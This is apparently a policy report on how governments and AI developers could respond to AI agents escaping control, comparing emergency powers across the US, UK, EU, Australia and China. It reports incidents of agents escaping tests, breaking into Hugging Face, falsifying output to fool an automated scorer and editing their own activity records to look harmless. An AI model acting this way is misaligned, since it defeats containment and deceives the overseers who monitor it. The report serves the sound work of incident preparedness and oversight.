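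Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety rules) and other problems. This could become the hotline that Wasil and colleagues wanted. Its usefulness will depend largely on how broadly Michael defines "other problems". The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May were the kind of early sign worth reporting, even though they were neither a jailbreak nor an obvious breach.

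According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the government also has a voluntary accord with six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as a call for companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

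*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides the clearest division of federal work. It told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

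The order would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the attack took place in July. OpenAI also never intended to release its research model, so officials would have had no release to prepare for. More fundamentally, officials can use a test of hacking ability to learn what a model could do, but not to detect that 700 agents are already doing it.

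The order also states that nothing in its frontier-model section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an analysis of the order, concluded that federal leverage comes from incentives and partnership rather than compulsion.

| Body | What it may order | What it may advise on | What it can only request |
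|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | No powers of its own announced | Federal policy, including advice to the president | Prompt incident reports from companies |
| CAISSI, at NIST | Nothing | Testing methods, standards and incident practices | Access to companies' models |
| NSA, including its AI Security Center | Which models count as "covered"; it has no general power over AI companies | Foreign threats, and the security of models and military systems | Early access to covered models |
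| CISA | Security measures on federal civilian agencies' computers | Defence of private networks and infrastructure | Most cooperation from private companies |

If an agent got into government computers, the NSA could also have a role because its director is National Manager for national security systems, which are mainly military and intelligence networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) gives the National Manager a seat on the committee that coordinates the defence of these networks. CISA does the comparable job for civilian agencies, so an agent that spread from one kind of network to the other would involve two sets of responders.

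### CISA's absence from the task force

Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the new task force. A month later, experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

The criticism is reasonable. If an agent got into a water company's control systems, someone would have to explain what had happened and help the company's engineers disconnect the right machines. CISA has spent years getting to know such operators. Intelligence officials have less experience with this work, and some operators may be reluctant to show an intelligence agency their networks.

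CISA's weakened state is a reason to rebuild the agency rather than leave it off the task force, since no other body has its contacts. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that it had lost roughly a third of its staff and had cut back its help to infrastructure operators. In November it still had an acting director, while Trump's nominee, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, awaited confirmation. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, described a wider turnover among the administration's senior cyber officials.

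CISA still has some role in AI. It co-wrote the October practices for companies, and the June order gives it several tasks, such as helping rural hospitals and local utilities obtain AI-based defences. In August a group proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Designation would give AI companies access to federal services and resources. It would also give CISA a clearer claim to coordinate a response, but would not by itself give the agency the power to shut anything down.

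The task force has at least taken up one of the operators' concerns. At a meeting on 12 November, it discussed how to encourage them to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). AI developers also fear legal consequences, so any protection would work better if it covered them too.

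### Could the government order a shutdown?

In most incidents nobody would need to compel a developer to act, just as nobody had to compel OpenAI or AISI. Compulsion matters when a company disagrees about the danger or does not want to cut off paying customers. A cloud provider might prefer an order, because customers could sue it for switching off their machines without one.

Wasil and colleagues recommend halting a dangerous model within 48 hours, but they do not identify a law that would allow it. None of the existing laws that might be used fits well. They suggest future work on what the government would need, including knowledge of where large data centres are and the ability to shut one down quickly.

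Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get what they needed from private factories. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Congress has since defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure.

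The government could try to allocate a data centre's processors to itself, which would leave the agent with nothing to run on. As a partial precedent, the disaster agency FEMA used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country, which shows that the power can block deliveries as well as speed them up. Using it to switch off a customer's software would still be new, and a company could argue that Congress meant the power for shortages. The Act protects companies from liability when they comply with an order, which would reassure a cloud provider worried about lawsuits. The penalty for wilfully disobeying is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, though the risk of prison might deter its executives.

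The Act also lets the government demand information, which is probably its best use in an AI emergency. Biden's order used this power to make developers report their test results, though critics thought that stretched the law. A president could also use it to demand an agent's logs from a developer, or a list of every place where a model is running. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so a plan should not assume it will always be in force.

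The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes, at least in substantial part, from outside the United States.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could apply to cloud providers. In January 2021, Trump used it to tell the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the identity of foreign customers who rent American servers, and to allow restrictions on some foreign accounts. The law would therefore suit a case in which foreign criminals ran an open-weight model on rented American machines. It fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because the agents belonged to an American developer and ran on its own systems. Government lawyers might find a foreign investor or customer with an interest in the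 property, but they would still have to explain how the threat came from abroad.

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the power people usually mean when they talk about an American internet "kill switch". Once the president has proclaimed a war or the threat of one, it lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication". The powers over radio apply in a much wider range of circumstances, including any national emergency or public peril. In principle, a president could therefore shut down wireless links in circumstances where section 706 would not allow shutting down the cables that connect data centres.

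An accidental escape is not a threat of war, and it is unclear whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication, since its main business is computing. Closing the data centre's connections would stop an agent from reaching anyone outside, but the agent could keep running inside. Every other customer in the building would also lose service.

The Stafford Act, which governs federal help after hurricanes and floods, pays for emergency work and lets the president direct federal agencies to assist states. It would be useful if a shutdown or an attack left hospitals without working computers, but it gives the president no general authority to order a private company to stop running software.

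The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, so it could make them disconnect a dangerous AI product within hours. Under a 2021 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant cyber incident, which lets CISA coordinate the response and draw on a special fund. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules under which infrastructure companies must report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. None of these powers lets CISA switch off a private company's system.

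The courts may offer a more practical route. In April 2021, a judge allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers without first telling their owners. A judge could perhaps also let the FBI seize or disconnect a server that an AI agent was using to break into other people's systems. Such an order would apply to particular machines, and the judge would provide an independent check before the FBI acted.

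But a warrant normally requires evidence of a crime, and federal hacking offences depend on what a person knew or intended. The June order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", which plainly covers a criminal who uses an AI agent to hack. It fits less well if a developer's agents, during a test, attacked a company that nobody had chosen as a target. A prosecutor would have a better case if the developer learned of the attack and let it continue.

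A president might also claim the constitutional power to act without any of these laws. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him. A court might be more sympathetic to an order lasting a few hours during an obvious catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of that when the order arrived.

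The government has several ways to demand information, help victims and protect its own computers, but no law that clearly allows it to stop a privately run AI system for being out of control. The bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI shutdowns is an attempt to create one.

### The danger of giving a president this power

The power to switch off computing could do great harm if a president abused it. Newspapers, political campaigns and protest groups use the same commercial clouds as AI agents, so a president who could close a data centre by announcing an AI emergency could silence critics. The president could also favour one AI company by shutting down its rival. Outsiders would find the announcement hard to challenge, as in the Australian Medicare case, because the evidence might be logs that only the government and the developer had seen.

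Civil-liberties lawyers have made a similar case against section 706 for years. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice warned in The Atlantic in 2019 that a president might use it to take control of internet traffic. In 2010, senators proposed emergency powers over the private networks behind critical infrastructure, and critics called the bill a kill switch. The bill limited the measures to 30 days at a time and required the least disruptive means feasible. The following year its sponsors added an explicit ban on shutting down the internet, but Congress never passed the bill.

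Leaving the power with companies is also dangerous. In one of their additional scenarios, Wasil and colleagues describe a developer whose leaders use a powerful AI to seize control of the country. That possibility is remote, but it is easier to imagine executives keeping a dangerous system running because stopping it would ruin them.

The usual proposal for reforming emergency powers is to require congressional approval. A president can now extend a national emergency for years by renewing it annually, and if the president objects to ending it, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, would end most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them.

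Thirty days is too long for an AI shutdown. A government could use one to close a news service's servers a week before an election, and the election would be over before Congress voted. The 2010 bill's requirement to use the least disruptive means is more useful. An order could apply to one named model or account and lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless a judge extended it. CAISI could give the judge a technical assessment independent of the officials who wanted the shutdown.

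These limits would rarely hinder a real response. Closing a whole data centre should require approval from more than one official and much stronger evidence than pausing one test. The order should go first to the developer's engineers, who can usually stop one model without cutting off anyone else.

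## Emergency powers in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and China

An American president would be giving orders to American companies, but most other governments would be dealing with a system that a foreign company had built and was probably running abroad. They can give orders to people on their own territory and threaten to close their market to the company, but otherwise they can only ask for cooperation.

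### Who would lead in the United Kingdom

Britain usually gives each kind of emergency a lead department, which writes the plan in advance and coordinates the response. By October 2026 ministers had not publicly named one for AI loss of control.

In February an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the main risks facing the country, would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already called AI a "chronic risk" (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The technology department, DSIT, had loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register.

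Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually make a country more vulnerable. The national register also covers acute risks, which are single events such as a flood or a blackout. It gives each acute risk a scenario that hospitals, councils and power companies can use for planning. The answer in February included no similar scenario for an AI that nobody could stop.

DSIT also answered a second question, about how the government coordinated its preparations across departments. Narayan's reply of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's research and a fund distributing up to £27 million for alignment work, but did not mention any coordinating body.

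The government then abolished DSIT. According to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026), peers were pressing the new administration in July to clarify its strategy for AI and science. DSIT had been keeping the loss-of-control scenarios, and it had either closed or was about to close when OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Narayan, who by then attended cabinet as AI minister, gave a fuller answer on 12 October. The statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), promised a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the culture and digital department and AISI were helping to develop the plans, which Narayan described as "first steps". A separate AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the prime minister, but it covers AI policy as a whole.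 In its press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office accepted that an incident involving agents could move faster and spread further than the emergencies governments are designed for.

Until those plans exist, the NCSC would probably take charge of an agent that broke into British computers, since POST describes it as leading the country's defence against cyber threats. AISI would advise. This would probably be enough for an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion. It is less clear who would take charge of an agent that moved money or operated machinery without hacking anything.

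### CLTR's framework

The think tank CLTR had proposed a more complete system in September 2025. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that CLTR modelled it on Britain's approach to biological security and gave it four objectives:

- Anticipation: the government obtains information about threats from frontier AI, so that officials can assess the risks and write scenarios.
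- Prevention: the government and companies manage the threats they already know about, in proportion to the risk.
- Preparation: officials regularly test how ready the whole of society is to respond, and the leading AI companies take part.
- Response: ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an incident.

CLTR wanted the government to put these powers in its promised AI bill. Ministers would be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents. CLTR also asked the government to publish a national AI security strategy, so that Parliament and the public could hold somebody responsible for the whole system.

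The report made 34 proposals, according to TIME. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told the magazine that ministers in an emergency might pull levers and find that "they're not really attached to anything". CLTR accepts that dangerous models will be more widely available than it would like, and prepares for the consequences instead of seeking to regulate the models. TIME suggested that this approach could appeal to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

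The approach is realistic, but restricting access has limits. If an American company blocked its model for everyone in Britain, British criminals would find the model harder to misuse, and British agents built on it would stop working. But an escaped agent running in a Texas data centre could keep attacking a hospital in Manchester, because it would not be using the British service. To stop it, ministers would need the power to direct the company itself, which is the power a foreign company could most easily ignore.

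In the terms of the threat model in CLTR's February 2026 report on governing loss of control, emergency powers can reduce an AI's empowerment but can't make it corrigible. A government that wants developers to build in a reliable shutdown therefore has to require it long before the emergency.

### Do ministers really lack the powers?

CLTR argued that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a ...". This seems at odds with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which contains some of the broadest emergency powers in British law.

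Part 2 of the Act lets the King make emergency regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them instead if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. Three conditions apply:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The country urgently needs new rules to prevent, control or mitigate it.
- Existing laws might be too slow or not effective enough.

An emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom. Such damage can mean deaths or disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, to communications or to health services. An AI shutting down hospitals would clearly meet this definition.

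Emergency regulations in the United Kingdom can do almost anything that an ordinary Act of Parliament can, provided their measures are appropriate and proportionate. Ministers could use them to requisition a data centre, ban a particular use of computers or order an operator to disconnect a customer. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for up to three months. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

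CLTR's claim is therefore too strong for a catastrophe involving machines in Britain, but much closer to the truth for smaller incidents. An agent that had broken into two companies and was reading their passwords would probably not threaten serious damage to human welfare, and ministers would have to wait until it did. A narrow definition of loss of control creates the same problem.

Nobody has practised using the powers against an AI either. No government has used Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act since Parliament passed it, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act. Officials would have to draft regulations during the incident, and a data centre might have no safe procedure for carrying them out. Shaffer Shane told TIME that laws 20 or 50 years old might not suit this kind of technology, and CLTR probably had the Civil Contingencies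 Act in mind, among others.

The Communications Act 2003 is narrower, and lets ministers have a telecoms service suspended to protect public safety or national security. Like the American power over wire communications, this power could cut off an agent only by cutting off everyone else on the same service.

### From the AI bill to the cyber bill

The AI bill that CLTR hoped to influence had still not become law in November 2026. That month, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, no mandatory incident reporting, and weak controls on what developers do with models before release.

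Ministers have turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, drinking water and health. The trade association ADS explains in *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* that the bill would let the Secretary of State instruct regulators and the organisations they oversee to isolate high-risk systems. The power is for circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests", according to a government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers could use it to isolate systems that an AI agent might attack, but they would still need another way to stop the agent.

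The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more direct power. His amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let ministers acquire the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a breach of an important computer network, and that there was a reasonable likelihood of the breach causing a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

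The amendment deals well with the practical side of a shutdown by requiring data centres to be ready to carry one out. They would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If the minister intervened directly because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

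But the wording covers only AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, which it defines as systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. OpenAI's research model was available to neither. A minister might therefore have no power to stop a similar model from attacking British hospitals, even if it were running in Britain.

MPs debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the House of Lords should take up the idea. Peers called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), which also argued that British firms needed to rely less on foreign technology. Sobel's more drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence,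 won the support of over 70 MPs and peers, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

Another, less drastic amendment before MPs in June would have required the national cyber incident team to share technical details with AISI within 72 hours of a report that materially involved machine learning. This would have helped get reports from the people who deal with hackers to the people who understand AI agents.

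The government tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and stopping them from happening again, so on that account it is mostly a power to investigate. The article adds that later regulations will set out the details after consultation.

In a critical UnHerd article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and penalise it for refusing. Smith objected that Parliament would have only about a day to scrutinise such a power.

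The complaint about the process is fair, but the supplier route is a sensible way to reach foreign companies. It gives Britain a claim over a company because British hospitals and power stations depend on its product. It would not cover a developer with no such customers, or an experimental model that no British company was using.

### The European Union's power over the market

In the EU, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. National governments are responsible for national security and hold most emergency powers, such as closing a data centre. In a large cross-border cyberattack, national cyber agencies would coordinate through an existing network. The Commission could therefore be dealing with the developer while 27 governments tried to protect their own computers.

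Under the AI Act, the Commission can first demand documents and information from a developer. If these are inadequate, or if it suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can test the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a risk. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had been able to enforce these powers since 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

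These powers apply abroad more clearly than any others in the four jurisdictions. The Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. An American developer with billions of euros in European sales has a strong reason to cooperate.

Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules. Companies that sign the Code must define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. These estimates could give officials months to prepare for a more dangerous model.

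The Commission would find it harder to act within hours. A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission restricts its model, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. Withdrawing a model from the market also has the same weakness as CLTR's power to restrict access, because an escaped agent can keep operating without European customers. The Commission's powers seem better suited to making developers behave well between emergencies.

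A first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the escapes that both had disclosed. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

The companies may have a good defence. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's exemption for research and testing puts the tests outside the Commission's powers. As with the Act's reporting duties, the argument is stronger for OpenAI's research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

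The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, in which a company tries out a system for its intended purpose to collect data about it. An agent that escapes by accident and breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but its escape does not fit that description well.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission could recall a popular chatbot over a moderate risk but could not use the same powers against a more dangerous model attacking European servers from a laboratory. National police could still investigate the hacking as a crime. Sobel's amendment has a very similar gap, also because legislators wrote the rules for products, whereas the largest escapes of 2026 came from tests.

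### Australia's cyber default

Australia's crisis framework lists particular hazards and designates a leader for each, but AI is not on the list. The National AI Plan of December 2025 says the government will handle AI incidents within this framework. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, warns that officials could default to the arrangements for cyberattacks. The cybersecurity minister would then lead, the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate, and responders would follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan.

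Grundy and Sadler argue that this would bring together the wrong people and give them the wrong instructions. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a chatbot coached someone through making a biological weapon, no system would have been breached. If a model copied itself and avoided its operator's control, they argue, the harm would come from its own behaviour rather than from a compromised system.

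The definition is less of an obstacle than they suggest, because the Hugging Face attack affected confidentiality, and so did the Medicare portal incident if the prime minister's account is right. Their concern about people is more persuasive. Australia's emergency officials regularly deal with power companies and telecoms operators, but AI developers and safety institutes have little experience of Australian emergency management. Emergency officials should meet the developers and institutes before a crisis.

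One proposal would make AI a separate hazard in Australia's crisis management framework, with its own plan. The National Coordination Mechanism, which brings officials and industry together in a crisis, would add AI companies, independent experts and data centre operators to its contacts. The plan would list possible actions, such as restricting a model, reversing an update or isolating affected computers, and specify who could authorise each. It would also cover the side effects of switching off an AI that essential services rely on. Officials would rehearse the plan through the national exercise programme.

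Australia's government can already order the owner of a critical infrastructure asset to provide information or take action during a serious incident, under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, if existing rules are not enough. In a serious cyber incident, it can as a last resort authorise the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), its signals intelligence agency, to act on the owner's computers. This goes further than CISA's powers over private companies in the United States.

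But the Act applies to assets in Australia. Grundy and Sadler add that it does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk, and they want the government to make sure it covers providers of high-end AI computing. That would help if a rogue agent were running in Australia. For models and companies abroad, they recommend channels through the defence and foreign ministries, particularly to the United States.

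The Medicare portal incident shows how much crisis planning depends on those channels. The task force and inquiry that followed could help establish what happened, but even an excellent crisis plan would have gone unused for the 84 days before OpenAI told the government.

### China's plan and how far it has gone

In February 2025, China added AI security to its National Emergency Response Plan, listing it with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country should set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes as well as ordinary software failures.

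Open Forum calls China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. That is generous if it refers only to the February document, since listing AI there does not tell anyone how to respond. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued more useful guidance in September 2025. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

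China therefore has a common severity scale for AI incidents, which American companies still lacked in October 2026. But TC260 took the ten categories from an existing standard, and they include cyberattacks, tampered models and hidden backdoors. A provider could follow the guidelines carefully and still have no practised way of dealing with an agent that kept working after someone told it to stop.

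The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance, addresses loss of control more directly. TC260 and CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, first published it in 2024 and updated it in September 2025. The new version includes "prevent loss of control" among its principles and calls for wider agreement on how to deal with the risk jointly.

In China, the measures known to be in place apply before an emergency occurs. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values". Seventeen leading companies promised in December 2024 to test their models throughout the models' life cycle, and five more signed an updated version in 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate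 themselves, but it did not publish the results.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They also focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes, so their proposals offer little to officials planning how to respond to an emergency.

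China's government could compel a domestic company more easily than the other three could, and a Chinese developer could hardly expect a court to protect it from an order to stop. The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the emergency system. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online AI services, would probably manage an incident involving one. Chinese law allows temporary limits on network communications in a region during a major security incident if the State Council approves. The Emergency Response Law also lets officials requisition property and close premises.

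Broad powers don't guarantee a good response. China's regulators must learn of an incident before they can order anything, and an engineer who expects punishment may hide a warning. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in China. Like the EU AI Act, they don't cover internal research, though officials could use other laws.

### Reaching a developer abroad

To protect potential victims, every government can warn hospitals, order an infrastructure operator to disconnect and perhaps block traffic from a particular address. These measures give responders more time, but the agent keeps running. The developer can end the run in minutes if it knows about the problem and its controls work. American companies develop most frontier models, so somebody usually has to reach one of those companies or persuade the American government to help.

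Hugging Face could not have made that call on 13 July, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. A foreign government would be in the same position unless several developers agreed in advance to answer urgent requests to confirm whether agents were theirs. Each company would need a duty officer with access to its logs and permission to reply without waiting days for legal advice. This arrangement would not require a new treaty, and it would probably help more in the first few hours than the power to impose a very large fine.

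Control over market access is a slower form of pressure, and it has drawbacks. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. A country that lost access to the newest models might also lose tools it needed to find and fix security flaws. Governments therefore have reason to use this pressure carefully, though a few late releases are worth accepting if the rules prevent even one serious incident.

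The dependence also gives the US government leverage over its allies. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, pointed to a recent American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. She also said that Amazon and Microsoft had an estimated 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. British ministers could give orders to those companies' data centres in Britain, but would rely on American firms to carry them out. Even AISI has had to negotiate its access to unreleased models, and Narayan's October statement describes weeks of work with the developers and the US government to keep it.

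For open-weight models, domestic powers over data centres matter more than any power over the company that trained them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more of these models, and that they are difficult to control after release. The Chinese government could order a developer to withdraw a model, but copies would keep running in Britain, Australia and elsewhere, and each government would have to find those on its own territory.

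Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to make progress. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the day of the October statement, that openly distributed models made it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island". The committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention could eventually oblige countries to stop an AI on their territory from harming another country, but negotiations could easily take longer than a year.

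The table compares what each government could do now.

| Jurisdiction | Lead authority | Power to compel | Reach over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None announced; probably the NCSC if an agent breaks into computers | Very broad on British territory if serious damage threatens, but untried; no specific power to halt a model | Voluntary cooperation with AISI; the October clause could cover suppliers to essential services |
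| European Union | The Commission for general-purpose models; national governments for most emergency measures | Testing, restriction, withdrawal and recall of models, backed by fines | Any company with a general-purpose model on the EU market, but probably not its tests of unreleased models |
| Australia | The cybersecurity minister by default, with Home Affairs coordinating | Orders to owners of critical infrastructure, with ASD intervention as a last resort | Requests to the company or its government |
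| China | The State Council overall; probably the Cyberspace Administration for online AI services | Broad powers over companies, premises and networks | Can block a foreign service in China, but cannot make its developer shut it down |

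## What AI companies and cloud providers would do in the first hours and days

In most incidents, staff at an agent's developer or at a cloud provider would be the first people able to stop it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, contains the US government's fullest advice on how developers should prepare.

### The October guidance

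*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argued in August that the Hugging Face attack exposed deep flaws in both developers' security and government oversight of AI. The October guidance deals mainly with developers' security, and companies are free to ignore it. It is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the guidance is especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The largest escapes of the summer involved models of these kinds.

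In its announcement, the NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. But much of the advice would be no use to a hospital that buys access to an agent. The hospital could limit what the agent reaches and rehearse switching it off, but it could not secure the developer's monitors or search for copies of the model.

The ten practices fall into five stages, which broadly follow NIST's cybersecurity advice. Each practice addresses something that went wrong in 2026.

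| Stage | Practice | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | OpenAI's agents escaped through a server they all shared |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond | On-call staff let OpenAI's test continue after the June alarm |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Nobody was watching AISI's evaluation as it ran |
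| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | OpenAI's agents falsified passages to fool an automated scorer |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | An agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day |
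| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same attack separately |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Australia heard about the Medicare portal after 84 days |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI confirmed the German wiki case only after Reuters published it |

Much of the detail is ordinary good security, such as giving each program only the access it needs. The new parts account for an intruder that is the company's own software and may behave differently each time it runs. A careless setting in an ordinary test system might go unnoticed for years, but NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit such mistakes frequently.

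They therefore recommend running agents on machines that the company uses once and then discards, and letting agents communicate with one another only through intended channels. An agent that needs a network should be able to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Companies should also look for places where an agent could leave something for later, and for any way it could copy the model's parameters or run the model unmonitored. They also recommend giving the agent clear instructions about the limits of its task, which would be pointless with ordinary software.

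To prepare staff, the agencies also ask companies to agree on warning signs and a way of scoring severity, hold drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders, and work with independent auditors. The scoring could matter a great deal. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. No company could give each of those a full emergency response.

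Johnson also understood the guidance as a warning against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. The passage quoted in support is narrower, advising companies to have both humans and AI systems attack their controls before using them, and to use AI for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The broader worry is still justified. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their tests because there is too much data for people to read. That makes practice 4 especially important, since there may be no human to catch what a faulty monitor misses.

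### Limiting what an agent can reach

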